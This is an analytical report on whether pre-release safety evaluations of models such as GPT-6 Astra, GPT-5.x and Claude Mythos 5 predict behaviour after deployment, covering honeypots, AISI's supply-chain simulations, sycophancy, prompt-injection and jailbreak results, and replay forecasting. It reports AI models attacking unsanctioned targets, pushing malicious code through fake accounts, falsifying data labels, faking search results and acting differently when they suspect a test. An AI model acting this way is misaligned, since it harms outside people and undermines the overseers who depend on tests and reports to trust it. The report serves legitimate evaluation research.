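| False data labels in simulated research | Run by Apollo | 36% (36 of 100) | 0.17% (17 of 10,000) |

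One possible reading of the table is that the fix targeted the incident. Failures disappeared on the honeypot test and on the message board test, which also drew on what OpenAI had learned from Hugging Face. On ordinary workplace tasks with default settings, the failure rate fell only by a factor of 2.7. Without the rules on asking for approval, it fell from 18.8% to 3.4%, a factor of 5.5.

Apollo's result counts against this reading. Falsifying research data has little to do with attacking a neighboring computer, yet the rate fell about 200-fold. Apollo was cautious about its findings because it had only three days for testing and Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. The automatic reviewer's result doesn't fully fit this reading either, since OpenAI wrote that test after training and still found no failures.

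Besides the static jailbreaks, half of which came from an unfamiliar attacker, OpenAI tested Astra against attackers that hold a conversation and adapt to the model's replies. It had kept these conversational attackers out of training and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained against. Astra withstood them better than earlier models did.

The prompt injection results show that the size of an improvement can depend heavily on who supplies the attacks. OpenAI used GPT‑Red, its automated attacker, both to train Astra and in its internal tests. On the internal tests for instructions hidden in outside material, the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, tried 1,810 attacks it had collected in a public arena earlier in 2026. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra,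 a factor of 3.2.

The internal figures are averages per attack, while Gray Swan's allow 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent, 15 attacks at the internal rates would succeed at least once about 44% of the time before and 3% after, a drop by a factor of about 14, so the difference in units explains little of the discrepancy. Gray Swan's attacks may have been of kinds that are harder to defend against, or Astra may have learned to resist GPT‑Red in particular. Either way, Astra improved substantially against attacks from outside OpenAI, but much less than on the internal test.

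### The UK institute's simulation

Before Astra's release, AISI tested it for the same general failing in a new setting. The institute based the test on recent supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker inserts harmful code into software that other people use. It gave Astra a hard cybersecurity problem that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and made it look as if someone had left internet access on by accident. Other language models wrote the responses to Astra's actions, so none of those actions reached a real person or system.

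According to the summary in OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 95% ranges, about 9.5% to 15.2% and 0.1% to 1.4%, do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

Astra therefore usually stayed within a limit once the instructions stated it. But the 12% is more relevant to OpenAI's claim, because the honeypot also tests whether a model stays within unstated limits. In a subset of runs chosen because they were more likely to lead to such attacks, Astra's reasoning always addressed what was in scope, so it had not simply overlooked the issue. It often requested the user's permission, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

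AISI's fuller report, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published on September 28, states that Astra took unsanctioned actions at a higher rate than both GPT‑5.6 Sol and GPT‑5.5. Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026), on the news site The Next Web, gives the headline figure for Astra as 29.2%. ctsd's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a German IT company's article that relies on other reporting, gives 6.3% for Sol. Astra's 29.2% is more than twice the 12% in the system card, presumably because the two figures cover different versions of the simulation or count different actions. AISI's ranking of the models is the reverse of OpenAI's, and it is more informative than either percentage.

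Sol, the older model, had a failure rate of around 50% on OpenAI's test and about 6% on AISI's, while Astra's rose from 0% to 29%. A difference in difficulty alone would have moved both models' rates in the same direction, so the tests must measure partly different things.

In OpenAI's test, the forbidden target is a piece of infrastructure next to the assigned one, and the model attacks it by technical means. In AISI's test, the target is on the open internet, and an attack can involve deceiving people over many steps, for example by first gaining their trust with useful contributions. OpenAI's test used real software with a planted weakness, while AISI's used a world that other language models made up as they went along. OpenAI also chose the hardest problems available, so that a model that got stuck would have a strong reason to cheat.

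These differences leave more than one possible explanation for Astra's results. Astra may have learned only to leave nearby test infrastructure alone. It may also be better at long, complicated attacks, and so have completed some that Sol would have abandoned or never thought of. Astra was the better hacker, solving 42.4% of ordinary ExploitGym problems to Sol's 30.3%. Or Astra may have attacked because it had guessed that the world was simulated, a possibility it often considered in its reasoning. In that case, the 12% would overstate how often it would attack real targets. AISI was still investigating this when Astra was released.

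A more controlled retest would keep OpenAI's method and change only the cases. Someone outside the training team would choose new hard problems, plant new weaknesses in different infrastructure, and run Sol and Astra with the same instructions and grader. If Astra still never attacked, its 0% probably would not be due to narrow fitting to the original honeypot. The result still would not show how Astra behaves toward people on the internet, which requires a test like AISI's.

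Commentators gave different weight to the two sets of results. The AI publication Transformer contrasted the "most aligned model" label with Astra's behavior in AISI's simulation, but noted the institute's caveat about simulated settings. *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* calls Astra far safer than Sol to use for practical work, but finds its status alarming on the separate question of whether much more capable successors would be safe.

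The evidence supports the claim that Astra oversteps less than Sol in many kinds of work, including on tests that OpenAI wrote after training. It doesn't show that the fall from about 50% to 0% measures how much safer Astra is when it works unsupervised on a cybersecurity problem, because Astra did worse than Sol on the one outside test of that situation.

### Replaying the July incident

One of the incidents behind AISI's simulation happened in the institute's own testing. In a July 2026 capture-the-flag exercise, AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards. According to OpenAI, the task named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not. AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions, 2 of them by OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software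 project. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the 95% range is about 11% to 35%.

AISI later rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and ran Mythos 5 and other models in it. This let researchers change one detail at a time, which they could not do with the original incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 again often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

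Given the second finding, a model asked in a release test whether an action is acceptable can correctly say that it isn't and then take it anyway. To find out whether a fix has worked, a developer needs to put the model in a position to act.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive of the models tested. The two organizations disagreed on whether the newer models attacked less because of better training or because they recognized the evaluation.

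Even if better training explains the improvement, the replay does not show how far it extends, because the replay is not strictly a fresh sample. AISI published its report on the incident on August 4, more than two months before the replay results, so a developer had time to study this failure and train against it. A lower attack rate is good evidence that a known failure has become rarer under known conditions. Testing whether related failures have also become rarer requires new scenarios, such as those Lynch and colleagues wrote after the blackmail fix.

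The replay also gives a reason to take Astra's attacks in AISI's other simulation seriously, even though Astra suspected, correctly, that nothing was real. Mythos 5 gave the same kind of reason for its actions in July, when the people it was targeting were real. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from other developers and recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. On that view, Astra's 60 attacks in 499 runs (12%) are a reason for concern, although it might attack real targets at a different rate.

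## How closely have pre-release scores matched behavior measured in real use?

In OpenAI's published comparisons, a large improvement on a pre-release test has usually come with some improvement in real use, but the two have rarely been the same size. In a few cases, one improved while the other got worse. Most of these tests use challenging prompts, so the comparisons look at how much the rates changed from one version to the next.

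### GPT‑5 and sycophancy

After withdrawing the April 2025 update to GPT‑4o, OpenAI trained GPT‑5 to be less sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored the model's replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal.

OpenAI then measured the result in two ways. Its offline test used a fixed set of messages that resembled production traffic and could prompt flattery. The average sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 for the latest GPT‑4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main, the fast model that answers most questions. OpenAI also ran early A/B tests, which gave some users the new model while others kept the old one. In a random sample of replies, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paid users. The carried-over shares are therefore about 1.1 and 1.4, meaning that sycophancy fell slightly more in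 real use than in the offline test.

Overfitting was an obvious risk here, because training had rewarded the model for low scores on much the same measure. The A/B results count against overfitting, since they come from new conversations with ordinary users. Changes in what people ask often distort before-and-after comparisons, but here both models were in use at the same time, so any such change would have affected both.

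OpenAI called the live measurement preliminary and published no sample sizes, margins of error or absolute rates. It also didn't say whether the same grader labeled the training, test and live replies. If one grader labeled all three, any kind of flattery it fails to detect would be missing from all the results. The test may have matched live use closely partly because its messages resembled production traffic. OpenAI built many of its later tests around known failures instead, and those have matched real use less well.

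### The October 2025 update on emotional distress

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to users in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that responses falling short of the company's guidelines became 65% to 80% less common. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores on difficult test conversations for the new version and the August version it replaced. The table combines the two sources and adds carried-over shares, which are calculated from OpenAI's figures.

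| Area | Failures on hard test, August → October | Fall on test | Fall in real use | Carried-over share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 72.7% → 7.4% | 90% | 65% | 0.46 |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 49.3% → 2.4% | 95% | about 80% | 0.53 |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% → 9% | 61% | 65% | 1.1 |

For psychosis and mania, the test results suggest that about 10% of poor responses would remain, but OpenAI estimates that 35% remained in real use. For emotional reliance, the test results suggest 5%, compared with an estimated 20% in real use. Real use improved greatly in both areas, but several times as many poor responses remained as the tests implied. Part of the mismatch probably comes from selection, since OpenAI had built both tests around its existing models' failures.

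Test results for self-harm also appear to match real use well, but the comparison is less direct. OpenAI credits the fall in failures in real use to additional safeguards as well as to the better model. It had also begun sending sensitive conversations to safer models, which a test of one model would not capture. The match also depends on which test is used. On the addendum's two self-harm tests, which cover users' intentions and requests for instructions, failures fell by only 47% and 44%.

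Sixteen days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported different test scores for the same August and October versions. Both now scored 89.3% on self-harm intentions, so the earlier improvement had disappeared. The August version's score on emotional reliance had risen from 50.7% to 68.8%. OpenAI had warned that these new tests might evolve. The revised scores barely change the carried-over shares for psychosis and mania (0.40) and emotional reliance (0.52), but no share can be calculated for self-harm intentions because the test scores no longer show an improvement.

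The production estimates, by contrast, are uncertain because the messages they count are rare. OpenAI estimates that only about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of a million messages would contain about 100. A detector that wrongly flagged just 1 in 10,000 of the other messages would produce about as many false alarms as there are real cases. OpenAI cautions that its estimates could change materially as its definitions and methods improve.

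OpenAI also had psychiatrists and psychologists rate more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations. They found that the new model gave 39% fewer undesired responses than GPT‑4o about severe mental health symptoms, 42% fewer about emotional reliance and 52% fewer about self-harm. These reductions are smaller than the automated ones, but the automated comparison used the August version of GPT‑5 as its baseline. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Random disagreement adds failures to both models' totals, which makes the percentage reduction look smaller than it is.

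### Live tests that disagreed with the hard cases

OpenAI released GPT‑5.1 in November 2025 and published its offline test scores alongside the direction of early A/B results for three sensitive areas. OpenAI had high statistical confidence in only one of the live results, because poor responses are rare and A/B tests are fairly small. That result was that GPT‑5.1 Thinking, the version that reasons for longer, encouraged emotional reliance less often in live use than GPT‑5 Thinking had. This contradicted the hard offline test, on which the failure rate had risen from 18.8% for GPT‑5 Thinking to 21.5% for GPT‑5.1 Thinking.

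On the hard mental health test, the Instant version failed about twice as often as the October model (11.7% against 5.6%), but the live measurement showed a slight improvement. On emotional reliance, both the test and the live measurement showed worse performance. OpenAI had low confidence in both live results, so neither is good evidence for or against the tests.

OpenAI says the conversations in its offline tests are close to a worst case. They are typically very long, and their earlier turns contain undesired behavior from past models. The new model has to notice that the conversation has gone wrong and correct it, whereas most users don't start from such a conversation. A model could become worse at recovering from another model's mistakes while making fewer mistakes itself, and the offline test would show only the decline.

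In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* also reported a disagreement between test scores and live results. On fixed self-harm prompts, the failure rate rose from 7.7% for GPT-5.2 Instant to 10.5% for GPT-5.3 Instant. With simulated users, it rose from 8.0% to 8.9%. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable self-harm responses during live experiments, and said it would investigate the disparity.

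The live experiments may have been too small to show an increase. Williams and colleagues found that about 5 in 100,000 replies from GPT‑5.2 Thinking broke the self-harm policy. If the rate in the live experiments started there and rose by the same factor as the failure rate on the fixed prompts, it would reach about 7 in 100,000. OpenAI would need roughly 2.8 million replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It did not publish the size of the experiments.

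Test scores can also differ from behavior in real use because the tested model is only part of the product. For GPT‑5.4 Thinking, OpenAI expected fewer violations in production than its model-only estimates implied. GPT‑5.3 Instant failed more often than its predecessor on sexual content, 13.4% against 7.4%, but ChatGPT has separate safeguards intended to catch such replies. Anthropic found some regressions in how Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled discussions of suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with them by changing the instructions Claude receives on claude.ai. That change does not necessarily protect people who use the models through another company's product.

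### Anthropic's synthetic and real conversations

Anthropic has published comparisons that fall between a synthetic test and a measurement of real use. In *Protecting the Wellbeing of Our Users* (2025), Anthropic describes taking real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users had shared through its feedback button, and having newer models continue them from the middle. The new model reads the older model's replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes it hard to change course. The table shows how often three models failed to respond appropriately, alongside results from two synthetic tests.

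| Model | Single synthetic messages with clear risk | Longer synthetic conversations | Continued real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (older) | 2.8% | 44% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.3% | 22% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.4% | 14% | 9% |

Opus 4.5 improved on Opus 4.1 by a factor of 2 on single messages, 3 in synthetic conversations and 7 in real ones. The synthetic tests correctly showed that Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were both better than Opus 4.1, but they understated Opus 4.5's improvement in real conversations. Anthropic later corrected Opus 4.5's score on the real conversations from 70% appropriate to 91%. With the original figure, Sonnet 4.5 would have scored higher than Opus 4.5 on real conversations, although it scored lower on synthetic ones.

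Results for sycophancy were less encouraging. In synthetic conversations, where one Claude model plays the user and another grades the transcript, the three Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1. When the 4.5 models continued older real conversations, Opus corrected course appropriately 10% of the time, Sonnet 16.5% and Haiku 37%.

Anthropic believes a trade-off between warmth and pushback is part of the explanation. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive, and had reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 still did extremely well on the synthetic test, so that test did not show the downside of the change. The low scores do not mean that Opus 4.5 flatters users 90% of the time. Anthropic used a broad set of conversations and did not select those in which the older model had behaved badly. It also gave no score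 for Opus 4.1 on this test, so the figures don't show whether the newer models had improved.

Neither set of real conversations gives a rate for production use, because people choose which conversations to share and the earlier replies come from older models. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) came closer, using a random sample of a million claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026. After removing repeat users, Anthropic found about 38,000 conversations in which someone wanted advice about their own life. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, with rates of 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality.

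Because of these differences, the overall rate measured in real use can change even when the model does not. Relationships were the topic of 12% of the advice conversations. If that share doubled and the rate of sycophancy within each topic stayed the same, the overall rate would rise from 9% to about 11%.

Anthropic studied what users did in relationship conversations before Claude gave in to them, such as criticizing its first assessment or adding a lot of one-sided detail. It used these patterns to create synthetic training scenarios for Claude Opus 4.7. When the models continued real relationship conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. It also improved on other topics, which suggests that the training taught it something broader than how to handle relationship disputes. Anthropic does not claim that the new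 data caused the improvement, because many other things changed between the two models. It published no production rate for Opus 4.7, so it is unknown whether sycophancy also halved in ordinary use.

### Challenging prompts against production rates

In the most detailed comparison, Williams and colleagues compared OpenAI's challenging-prompt scores with production rates for nine kinds of disallowed content. They covered three changes of Thinking model: GPT‑5 to GPT‑5.1, GPT‑5.1 to GPT‑5.2, and GPT‑5.2 to GPT‑5.4. The table shows the change from GPT‑5.1 to GPT‑5.2. The carried-over shares and 95% ranges are calculated from the published rates and do not appear in the paper.

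| Category | Failures on challenging prompts | Production rate per 100,000 | New production rate ÷ old (95% range) | Carried-over share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 15.9% → 2.1% | 38.0 → 17.8 | 0.47 (0.31–0.70) | 0.37 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 16.3% → 7.7% | 23.6 → 13.2 | 0.56 (0.35–0.90) | 0.77 |
| Harassment | 29.4% → 19.0% | 70.4 → 56.0 | 0.80 (0.62–1.02) | 0.52 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 8.7% → 0.9% | 9.4 → 7.2 | 0.77 (0.39–1.52) | 0.12 |
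| Self-harm | 7.2% → 4.7% | 5.5 → 5.0 | 0.91 (0.39–2.14) | 0.22 |
| Graphic violence | 14.5% → 9.1% | 11.3 → 11.4 | 1.01 (0.56–1.80) | −0.02 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 4.1% → 2.1% | 19.7 → 24.9 | 1.26 (0.83–1.92) | −0.35 |
| Sexual content | 6.6% → 3.9% | 53.0 → 88.7 | 1.67 (1.32–2.13) | −0.98 |
| Extremism | 0% → 0% | 2.0 → 0.8 | 0.40 (too few cases) | undefined |

The ranges assume one graded reply in each of about 200,000 conversations per model, the sample size that Williams and colleagues give. Some of their samples were probably larger, because they report a rate of 0.1 per 100,000 for extremism with GPT‑5, and a single case in 200,000 replies would be 0.5 per 100,000. The true ranges may therefore be somewhat narrower.

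GPT‑5.2 did better than GPT‑5.1 on the test in every category where either model had failed, and the average failure rate across the nine categories fell from 11.4% to 5.5%. In production, the nine rates added up to 233 violations per 100,000 replies for GPT‑5.1 and 225 for GPT‑5.2, a fall of 3% (95% range: a 15% fall to a 10% rise). Someone who saw only the test results would have expected the total to fall by about half.

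Hateful replies became less common in production between GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2, although the total does not show this. GPT‑5.1's rate is based on about 76 hateful replies and GPT‑5.2's on about 36, so the fall is too large to be chance, but it was much smaller than the fall on the test. Allowing for sampling error in production alone, the share of the test improvement that carried over is between 0.18 and 0.57. The test adds more uncertainty, but Williams and colleagues do not give its number of prompts. If it had 200 prompts on hate, GPT‑5.2 failed only about 4, and the range widens to roughly 0.10 to 0.64, which is still well below 1.

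Sexual content clearly rose in production, with about 106 replies for GPT‑5.1 and 177 for GPT‑5.2. Its fall on the test is less certain. If the two models' scores are treated as separate samples, OpenAI would have needed more than 500 prompts for a fall from 6.6% to 3.9% to exceed the 95% margin of error. The share of −0.98 is therefore less exact than it looks. The safer conclusion is that sexual content became considerably more common in production and the test did not predict the increase.

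The rates in testing and in use may differ partly because the conversations changed. Williams and colleagues had GPT‑5.2 write the next reply in conversations recorded while GPT‑5.1 was in use. About 38 in 100,000 of its replies contained disallowed sexual content, compared with about 56 for GPT‑5.1 in the same conversations. In conversations recorded while GPT‑5.2 itself was in use, its rate was about 100 per 100,000. GPT‑5.2 wrote both sets of replies, so the difference between its two rates probably comes from the conversations, unless the replay software also changed. GPT‑5.2 may therefore have been less likely than GPT‑5.1 to produce such content in response to a given request, as the test indicated, even though its rate in use was higher.

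For hate, some of the fall in production may have come from a change in conversations rather than a better model. On the same recorded conversations, the rate fell only from about 38 per 100,000 with GPT‑5.1 to 28 with GPT‑5.2. On conversations from GPT‑5.2's own period, GPT‑5.2's rate was 14. If the change in conversations did contribute, the test's sevenfold improvement exaggerated the model's progress even more than the production rates suggest.

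Production rates also vary while a single model is in use. For the typical category, Williams and colleagues found that rates varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although the largest changes in rates were between models. They note that OpenAI adjusted the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and made other changes during those weeks. A single production rate is therefore an average over a particular period, and the sampling ranges in the table do not include the week-to-week variation.

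### How often the test got the direction right

The challenging prompts predicted the correct direction for 7 of 13 changes of at least 1.5-fold (95% range about 29% to 77%), while replayed conversations did so for 12. This comparison is slightly unfair to the challenging prompts, because three of their six misses were ties in the extremism category. No model from GPT‑5 to GPT‑5.4 failed any of the test's extremism prompts, so the test could not predict a change in either direction, and Williams and colleagues counted each tie as wrong.

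The test also failed when it gave two models the same score but their behavior in use differed. Between GPT‑5.2 and GPT‑5.4, extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies, while both models had perfect test scores. Missing a change is a different kind of failure from predicting the wrong direction, though, and one of these ties is weak evidence against the test because the fall from GPT‑5.1 to GPT‑5.2 is based on about four replies from the older model and two from the newer one.

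Excluding the extremism category, the test was right in 7 of 10 cases. The 95% confidence interval is 40% to 89%, so the test could be little better than chance or quite reliable. The cases are not independent, because they come from only four models and the categories tend to rise and fall together. The test showed an increase in all eight categories with any failures from GPT‑5 to GPT‑5.1, then a decrease in all eight from GPT‑5.1 to GPT‑5.2. Production rates changed much less uniformly. The challenging prompts may partly measure how cautious a model is in general, and miss changes that affect only one kind of request.

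The three clear errors were sexual content from GPT‑5.1 to GPT‑5.2 and violent wrongdoing in the other two changes of model. In all three, the test's failure rate changed by less than 3 percentage points, which could be a handful of prompts. Across all 24 comparisons that were not ties, including those in which production barely changed, the test had the direction right in 12 of the 14 cases where its failure rate changed by more than 3 points, and in 4 of the 10 where it changed by less. The 3-point cutoff comes from looking at these results, so it needs checking on other models before anyone relies on it. It is plausible, though, because small changes on a test are more likely to be noise.

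### Why the score can't simply be converted

For hate, the carried-over share was 3.9 from GPT‑5 to GPT‑5.1, then 0.37 and 0.79 for the next two changes. Because it varied so much, a developer could not reliably measure it once and use it to correct later test results. The 3.9 means that production got much worse while the test result got only slightly worse. Over all three changes, the failure rate on the test fell by half, from 11.7% to 5.7%, while the production rate more than tripled, from 11.4 to 39.0 per 100,000.

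Williams and colleagues fitted a line through several versions to predict GPT‑5.4's rates, but this did not solve the problem. With only three earlier models, some of the lines sloped the wrong way. For sexual content, the published rates give a slope of about −0.96, meaning that models that failed more often on the test had failed less often in production. When GPT‑5.4's failure rate on the test rose to 6.7%, the line predicted that its production rate would fall to 53.9 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 110.2.

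The conversion also did badly where the test produced no failures. GPT‑5.4 failed none of the prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, so the predicted rate was 0.7 per 100,000. The actual rate was 11.4, about 16 times higher. Across the nine categories, the conversion's median multiplicative error was about 1.9. Assuming that GPT‑5.4 would behave like GPT‑5.2 gave a median error of about 1.4 and a closer estimate in five of the nine.

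OpenAI still cites results of this kind at launch. In September 2026, it described GPT‑6 Astra as significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios, based partly on the model's responses to challenging requests drawn from production. If Astra's failure rate on those requests fell by many percentage points, the GPT‑5 results suggest that violations probably also became less common in ordinary use, but they give no reliable way to estimate by how much.

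## Can replaying real conversations predict behavior after release?

Replaying recorded conversations through an unreleased model has predicted well which behaviors will become much more or less common, but it has predicted exact rates less well. OpenAI has published one test in which researchers fixed their forecasts before seeing the outcomes. In that test, replay did no better overall than assuming nothing would change.

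### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues describe the method in five steps:

1. **Sample conversations.** The developer picks user messages at random from recent use of the current model. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and discards the rest.
2. **Write new replies.** The unreleased model answers each chosen message, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
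3. **Look for new failures.** An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
4. **Fix the graders and forecast.** The developer writes a grader for each behavior on its list, including any new ones, and stops changing them. If a grader flags 20 of 100,000 replies, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
5. **Check the forecast.** After release, the developer runs the same graders on the new model's real replies and reports how far off the forecasts were.

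If the developer changed the grader between the forecast and the check, a wrong forecast could look right or a right one look wrong. Keeping the grader fixed avoids this, but the grader can then make the same mistake both times. A close match therefore shows that replay predicted what the grader would flag, which may differ from what a careful person would flag.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation, so the replay doesn't show how the conversation would have continued. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. The previous model also wrote the earlier replies in each conversation, as in Anthropic's tests with continued conversations.

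### Predicting the direction of change

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT‑5.4 Thinking and about 200,000 each from the Thinking versions of GPT‑5, GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 behaviors. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional reliance. The others were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing web search results. To detect them, the grader read the model's private reasoning as well as its answer.

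With four releases, the researchers could make three sets of forecasts, each using the previous model's conversations. Those for GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2 were retrospective.

To predict whether a behavior would become more common, the researchers had the old and new models answer messages from the same set of conversations and compared the two rates. This comparison cancels any bias from the replay software that changes both models' rates by the same factor. It gave the right direction for 12 of the 13 changes in harmful content of at least 1.5-fold (95% range about 67% to 99%), while the challenging prompts gave the right direction for 7. Across all 20 behaviors, the comparison was right for 84% of changes that large.

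Replay's advantage over challenging prompts is less certain than those totals suggest. The challenging prompts produced only ties on extremist content. Excluding that category, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10. For the 14 changes smaller than 1.5-fold, replay was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times, so neither was much better than chance.

Replay got the direction wrong for only one of the 13 large changes in harmful content, which was for sexual content in GPT‑5.2. It predicted that the rate would fall by about a third, but the rate in production rose 1.7-fold.

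### Predicting the rate

Forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs (20 behaviors for each of three releases). OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5. With an error of that size, the forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be either 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

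Assuming that each behavior's rate will stay the same from one model to the next predicts about as well as replay. This simpler forecast also gets a high correlation because some behaviors are a hundred times more common than others, and they mostly stay that way across models. For GPT‑5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for reusing GPT‑5.2's production rates. The median multiplicative error is about 1.5 for both.

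Williams and colleagues had planned a formal test of whether replay would beat this no-change forecast for GPT‑5.4. They scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the number of cases the grader later found. Replay scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviors but slightly worse on average, with a p-value of 0.66. If neither method were better, an average at least this favorable to replay would occur about two-thirds of the time. The table shows eight of the behaviors.

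| Behavior | GPT‑5.2's rate (no-change forecast) | Replay forecast | GPT‑5.4's actual rate | No-change error | Replay error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
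| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 3.2 | 21 |

*Rates are per 100,000 replies. Errors are multiplicative, so 1.0 is a perfect forecast.*

Replay's most accurate prediction was for false statements about tools. Their rate more than tripled, and replay predicted the new rate to within 5%. The least accurate prediction was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. Replay predicted that this behavior would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common.

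Those two behaviors and fabricated facts largely determined the test result. Each of the three moved the total score at least four times as much as any of the other 17 behaviors, so the p-value is weak evidence of how replay performs on a typical behavior. Replay was off by more than a factor of two for five behaviors, and its forecast was too low for all five, so a developer relying on it would have been too optimistic.

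Williams and colleagues point out that replay did better where it mattered most. For the 11 behaviors whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, it was closer than the no-change forecast 8 times. OpenAI's summary compares the two forecasts only for changes this large. But selecting behaviors that changed a lot favors replay, because a no-change forecast is bound to be wrong about them. Before release, a developer knows only which changes replay predicts. Replay predicted a rate at least 1.5-fold above or below GPT‑5.2's for 8 behaviors, and it was closer than the no-change forecast for only 4 of them.

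### Changes to the forecasts

Williams and colleagues preregistered the GPT‑5.4 study, filing their predictions and planned tests in a public registry before seeing the results. They filed the first version on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then made the replay more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20. They say nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21.

The later forecasts were therefore made without knowledge of the outcomes, but OpenAI did not have them when it released the model. After seeing the outcomes, the team also found two mistakes in the inputs. One made the forecasts from challenging prompts less accurate than they should have been. The other was a copying error that gave GPT‑5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes made replay look better by comparison. The table gives the p-values at each stage.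 A low value is evidence in favor of replay.

| Version | Against no change | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, after improving the replay | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts made before release passed neither test at the usual 0.05 threshold. Correcting the copying error moved replay's average score from slightly better than the no-change forecast to slightly worse. The final p-value for the comparison with challenging prompts is just below 0.05, but Williams and colleagues caution against treating this result as confirmatory, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

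The researchers deserve credit for publishing all three versions, including corrections that weakened their case. But the study is only one blind trial on one release, and its outcomes come from a two-week period that began a week after launch.

### Separating the sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the live product or because people start having different conversations. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran another replay after release, in which the new model answered messages from its own period of use. The error then splits into two factors:

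forecast / actual rate = (replay of old conversations / replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations / actual rate)

The same model and software produce both rates in the left-hand bracket, so that bracket measures the effect of changed conversations. The right-hand bracket compares a replay with real use over the same period, so it measures the effect of the replay software. The two brackets add up to D − R, the difference used earlier.

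For GPT‑5.4, the replay software caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect replay environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT, a mismatch they have since fixed. They find it encouraging that software caused these errors, because improving software is easier than predicting what users will ask.

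Figures for the earlier releases are less encouraging and include two large underestimates that better software would not have prevented. For sexual content in GPT‑5.2, the forecast was 37.8 per 100,000, the replay of new conversations gave 100.3 and the actual rate was 88.7. The software made the forecast about 1.1 times too high, while the change in conversations made it about 2.7 times too low. For violent wrongdoing in the same release, the change in conversations made the forecast four times too low, although rates this low rest on few cases.

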